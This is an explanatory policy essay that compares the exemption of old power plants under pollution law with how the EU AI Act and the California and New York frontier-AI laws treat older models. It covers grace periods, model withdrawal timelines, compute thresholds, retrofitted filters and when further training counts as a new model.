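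New York also prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. This includes companies that only keep an old model running. The statement offers little protection because it mainly identifies the company, its owners and whom to contact.

| Law | Duties that begin with a new or substantially modified model | Duties for models of any age |
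|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None, but models marketed since August 2, 2025 had no grace period | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary; risk controls for the largest models. Older models have until August 2, 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | Incident reports; framework and internal-use summaries from large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers |

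A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have barred states from adding certain duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors is rewriting it to allow stronger state laws.

### Grace periods and lasting exemptions

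The EU gives existing general-purpose models two extra years to comply, which is closer to the Clean Water Act's deadlines for existing factories than to the Clean Air Act's open-ended exemption.

Part of the EU's concession to older models may last, however. The European Commission does not require a provider to retrain a model from before August 2025 if the provider no longer has records of the training data, cannot remove the data's effects, or would face a disproportionate burden in recovering the information. Providers must disclose and justify any such gap.

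The same EU law has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and these are much more like the Clean Air Act. Systems already in use when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a system that is never redesigned could stay exempt indefinitely. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030.

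Until 2026, Article 111 of the EU AI Act exempted high-risk systems marketed before August 2, 2026. It now exempts those marketed before the rules begin to apply, so postponing the rules exempts more systems.

Neither California nor New York sets a date by which a developer must publish a transparency report for a model already in service, so older frontier models are exempt from that requirement indefinitely. The exemption spares the developer only the work of writing a report, whereas an exempt power plant could avoid installing a scrubber.

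Both states also leave out models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, whatever their age. That probably exempts more old models than new ones, because developers have tended to use more computing power to train each new generation. California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it may then need to pass another law.

Raising the threshold could create a new exemption for old models. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still describes the frontier. If the legislature raised the threshold to 10²⁷ operations, the incident-reporting rules would no longer cover an existing model trained with 3 × 10²⁶. By contrast, EPA's tighter standards for new power plants left earlier plants under whatever limit already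 applied to them.

### How long models last

Stavins expected exemptions for existing equipment to do the most harm where the equipment lasts a long time, as coal boilers do. Companies often withdraw hosted AI models within a year or two. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and that July removed it from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Anthropic also released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API in February 2026. Claude 3 Opus was available there for 22 months.

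Because models are withdrawn so quickly, a grace period can exempt them entirely. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 18 months before the EU's deadline for older models. Many hosted models are available for less than three years. Keith reported that at a panel in December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said "three years is a lifetime in AI" when criticizing a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for that long.

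Models' short lifetimes also limit the harm from delaying their replacement. Based on the earlier example, controls that added 25% to the price of a new model would keep a model with a two-year life in use for less than three extra months.

That calculation assumes that machines become more expensive to maintain as they age, which describes software poorly. A company retires a hosted model mainly because customers prefer newer ones and because the chips that run it could run something more profitable. Stavins's model still applies in its more general form, in which the owner should replace a machine when keeping it would earn less than starting over with a new one.

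Suppose a group of chips would earn $100,000 a day running a new model, while its daily earnings from the old model are falling by $2,000 each week as customers leave. The company should switch when the old model's earnings fall to $100,000 a day. A rule that reduced the new model's earnings by 2% would delay the switch by one week, and one that reduced them by 20% would delay it by ten. These figures are invented, but they show that the size of a rule's cost matters more than the fact that it treats new and old models differently.

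Once a company had written a transparency report, the cost of writing it would not delay the switch to the new model. The cost could only discourage the company from making the model, which is unlikely for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

A long wait for permission to release a new model would have a much larger effect. Getting a permit for a new coal boiler took longer, on average, than the time Claude 3.7 Sonnet was available in Anthropic's API. California and New York require a report before or at release, but not a permit.

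Published weights are more like the old boilers, and in one respect worse, because a downloaded file never wears out. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The Commission gives a rough formula for the number of operations needed to train a model of this type:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

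For Llama 3.1 405B, the result is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but less than half of California's threshold.

The Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market. A recall would end use of a hosted model through its provider. If the weights are published, it could stop official downloads but would not remove copies that people already have. People may stop using those copies once better models appear, even if they keep the files.

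### Whether new models are safer

Exempting old equipment is most likely to cause more total harm than having no rule if new equipment would be much safer than old equipment even without regulation. Old boilers and unregulated new ones differed little in their sulfur dioxide emissions. Newer AI models could be safer or more dangerous than older ones, because they may be able to do more damage but may also have better safeguards.

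In its 2026 amendments, New York's legislature found that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks unless companies develop them carefully. It also found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough about how the frameworks worked. These findings are legislators' judgments and do not measure how much harm old and new models cause.

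When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards than it had used for earlier models because it could not rule out that the new model would substantially help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Without safeguards, the new model was potentially more dangerous than earlier ones, but it is not clear whether it was more dangerous with the safeguards in place.

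The EU classifies a model by the danger it would pose without safeguards. The provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, but the European Commission will not accept that the provider's own safeguards have removed the risk. Those safeguards count only toward meeting the duties that come with the classification.

The difference can reverse the effect of a delay. In the invented example below, customers would switch from an old model to a new one at once if there were no rule. A rule requiring safeguards only on new models would make the new one more expensive and delay the switch by six months. The old model causes 4 units of expected harm a year, and the new one with safeguards causes 2. The two columns differ only in how dangerous the new model would be without safeguards.

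| Rule | First-year harm if an unregulated new model causes 10 units | First-year harm if it causes 2.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2.5 |
| Safeguards on new models only | 3 | 3 |
| Safeguards on all models, switch at once | 2 | 2 |

If unregulated new models are more dangerous than old ones, delaying the switch to new models is a benefit compared with having no rule. The usual complaint about new-source bias then applies only when the rule is compared with one that treats old and new models equally. If new models would have been safer even without the rule, the rule increases harm in its first year, as Gruenspecht calculated for carbon monoxide after the 1981 car standards.

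Neither column is likely to be right for every kind of harm. A new model might be better at refusing to help with common scams but also better at finding security flaws when someone gets around its safeguards. An average across all uses could hide both changes.

### Adding safeguards to old models

Retrofitting boilers is expensive partly because each one needs its own scrubber. A company that hosts several AI models, however, can build one filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers and use it with all of them. The European Commission notes that providers may be able to develop some safeguards once and apply them to every relevant model. A company can also monitor how customers use an old model and close the accounts of those who abuse it.

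Filters and monitoring work from outside the model, so the company can add them without retraining it. A filter still uses some computing power for every request and sometimes blocks harmless ones, but the company would face much of that burden with its new models anyway.

Changing the model itself is closer to rebuilding an old plant. Removing the effect of some training data from a model may require extensive further training, and the provider may not be able to confirm that the removal worked. The Commission's concession on retraining covers such cases. A sensible rule for old hosted models could therefore require filters, monitoring and incident reports immediately but be more lenient about how the developer trained the models.

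These measures do not work when people download a model's weights and run it on their own computers. They can leave out any filter the developer publishes with the model, and the developer cannot see what they ask it to do. A law could reach some copies by requiring cloud companies that run downloaded models for customers to add filters and monitoring. It would have little effect on people with enough hardware to run the models themselves.

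Regulators can therefore apply the same rule to old and new models only if a company still controls them. Studies of power plants could assume that EPA would find every large boiler, because a boiler, unlike a model, cannot be copied or moved to a private house.

### When further training makes an old model new

None of the AI laws has a direct equivalent to the yearly or hourly emissions tests for rebuilt boilers.

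In the EU, whether further training creates a new model depends on who does it. The European Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities and includes later work by the same provider, even after release. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, such work is "never a new model".

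Under the EU AI Act, a provider could greatly improve a model that was on the market before August 2025 and still have until August 2027 to comply. This gives providers some reason to keep building on an old model instead of starting again. Much smaller changes to an old power plant could end its exemption. The EU's leniency is temporary, though, and after the deadline the duty to manage systemic risk will apply for the rest of the model's life.

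Different rules apply if another company modifies the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification should create a new model. The modifying company generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could use up to 10²⁵ without exceeding that threshold. If it does become a provider, its duties cover only the modification.

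*Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary on a website about the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, gives substitute thresholds for when a company doesn't know how much computing power the original developer used. The thresholds are a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

Computing power is relatively easy to count but can be a poor measure of danger. Someone with access to a model's weights can often stop it from refusing harmful questions with a little more training, which may take far less than 1% of the computing power used to train the original model. Judged by its effects, this could be a major modification. The 20% cost limit in EPA's rejected 2003 rule had a similar weakness, because a project's cost is a poor guide to its effect on emissions.

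Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, judged case by case. A modification that uses more than a third of the original computing power is presumed to do so. A regulator might therefore argue that a small but dangerous modification also qualifies, although companies would find that harder to predict.

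California and New York give large developers much of the say over whether a model has been modified enough to need another transparency report. Developers have an interest in setting a high threshold, but they must explain in a published framework how they make this decision, and they must follow that approach. Owners of old power plants, by contrast, had to negotiate with EPA over the undefined word "routine".

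The two states also count the computing power used in later training toward a model's total. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would become a frontier model if its developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The law could therefore come to cover an old model that was originally too small to qualify.

Developers have less reason than power companies to avoid useful upgrades. Replacing a boiler's tubes could force a power company to buy a scrubber, whereas substantially modifying a frontier model in California only requires the developer to publish another transparency report. Bushnell and Wolfram found no noticeable loss of fuel efficiency from stricter enforcement even at power plants.

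Lawmakers may find it harder to keep focusing on individual models. According to a 2025 article from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, individual models are a poor target for regulation because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. A company could connect an old model to new tools and make it much more useful, or more dangerous, without training it further. Incident reporting avoids some of this difficulty because developers have to report serious incidents involving any of their frontier models, however old.

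### Would users stay with older models?

If rules made new models more expensive, slower to arrive or less likely to answer certain requests, customers could keep using an older model from the same company, download one with published weights, or choose a new model too small for the law to cover.

Unlike a car owner, who can decide to keep an old car, a customer of a hosted model can use it only as long as its developer keeps it running. Developers have good reason to move customers to newer models if the newer models earn more from the same chips. Downloaded weights are a more plausible way for users to avoid restrictions, because no company can take them away.

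Small new models could attract users too. Developers can make a small model capable through distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. The European Commission does not require them to count the computing power that went into the larger model toward the smaller one's total. A distilled model could therefore fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations yet be more capable than an older model trained with more. In that case, applying the rules to all old models above the threshold would still leave users an unregulated alternative.

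No published data seem to show whether the AI laws have caused any of these changes. A useful study would need each model's weekly usage, prices, release and withdrawal dates, training compute and safeguards in force, including data from before the rules began. Download counts would be a weak substitute for usage figures, because someone may download a model and never run it, or a cloud company may serve thousands of customers from a single download.

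Comparing California with other states would reveal little if developers offer the same models nationwide. It might be better to compare developers with revenue just above and just below $500 million, since only those above that threshold must publish frameworks and risk summaries. But so few companies train models above 10²⁶ operations that one company's decisions could determine the result.

Researchers could also look for an unusual number of models trained with just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, which would suggest that developers were designing models to avoid the rules. Small differences from the threshold would be hard to interpret in the EU, where the Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30% margin of error. If a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

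The EU's August 2027 deadline offers a more promising test. If many providers withdraw older models shortly before then, while models released after August 2025 stay in service, the cost of compliance may be the reason. Older models are more likely to be withdrawn anyway, so researchers would have to compare these withdrawals with those in previous years and in countries outside the EU.

Even good data on withdrawals would show only whether people kept old models longer. To find out whether the exemption increased harm, researchers would also need to know which models caused serious incidents and how often. The states' incident reports may help, but their public summaries will be anonymized and combined, so outsiders may not be able to tell old models from new ones.

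### Equal treatment at different levels

Governments could reduce new-source bias in AI law either by relaxing the rules for new models or by extending them to old ones. People may cite the record of old coal plants in support of either change, so evidence that the bias exists cannot settle the choice between them.

In the earlier example of ten boilers, no rule and a strict rule for all ten both treat the boilers equally, but having no rule produces more than eight times as much pollution. Someone who objects to unequal treatment could support either policy. To argue for looser rules, they would also have to show that the rules cost more than they are worth, or that extending them to old AI models is impossible or too expensive.

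### The case for relaxing the rules for new models

Power-plant owners kept old equipment longer, as both Nelson and colleagues and Bialek and colleagues found. This is the strongest power-plant evidence for relaxing the rules on new AI models. If expensive safeguards similarly kept people on old models with fewer safeguards and nearly the same capabilities, looser requirements for new models could reduce harm.

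The evidence on pollution is much less favorable. In Heutel's simulations, loosening the standard while keeping the exemption led owners to scrap more boilers but still raised emissions. Gruenspecht projected that a stricter car standard would raise emissions only slightly and temporarily, and Jacobsen and colleagues found that the benefits of later car standards far exceeded their costs.

These results depend on how much dirtier the old equipment was and what replaced it, and neither factor applies directly to AI. The results still show that a stricter standard has not necessarily backfired just because old equipment stays in use longer.

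Other arguments for lighter rules are that a company may spend time on reports that do little for safety, and that a competitor beyond the law's reach may avoid the cost entirely. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the duties on new frontier models.

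### The case for extending the rules to old models

Studies that compare the power-plant exemption with equal rules for old and new plants give more support for extending the rules. In Heutel's main simulations and Biewald and colleagues' calculations, equal rules cut sulfur dioxide emissions by more than half. The later sulfur cap also showed that a law can cover old plants without requiring the same equipment at each one.

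The practical case for applying new rules to existing models is probably stronger for hosted AI models than it was for boilers. A company can add the same filters to several models or move its customers to a newer one. Suddenly withdrawing a model would hurt some customers who had built software on it. A deadline of several months would give them time to switch, and would still be short compared with most hosted models' lives.

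Applying the law to every old AI model could also waste effort, as Bumpers argued about old power plants. An old model that cannot help with a serious attack may not need a new safety assessment. A regulator could base the requirement on what a model can do, regardless of its release date. That would exempt weak old models without exempting dangerous ones, although testing capabilities is harder than checking a release date.

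Extending the rules to existing models helps least with weights that people have already downloaded, because no later rule can reach every copy. This is also where the comparison with power plants is weakest. Requirements that apply before a developer publishes the weights are therefore especially valuable. But a strict rule for new models achieves less by itself when the models people have already downloaded are more capable. Someone who can get nearly the same dangerous help from an old download as from a new hosted model can easily avoid the new model's safeguards. Those safeguards still protect against the additional danger if the old model is far less capable.
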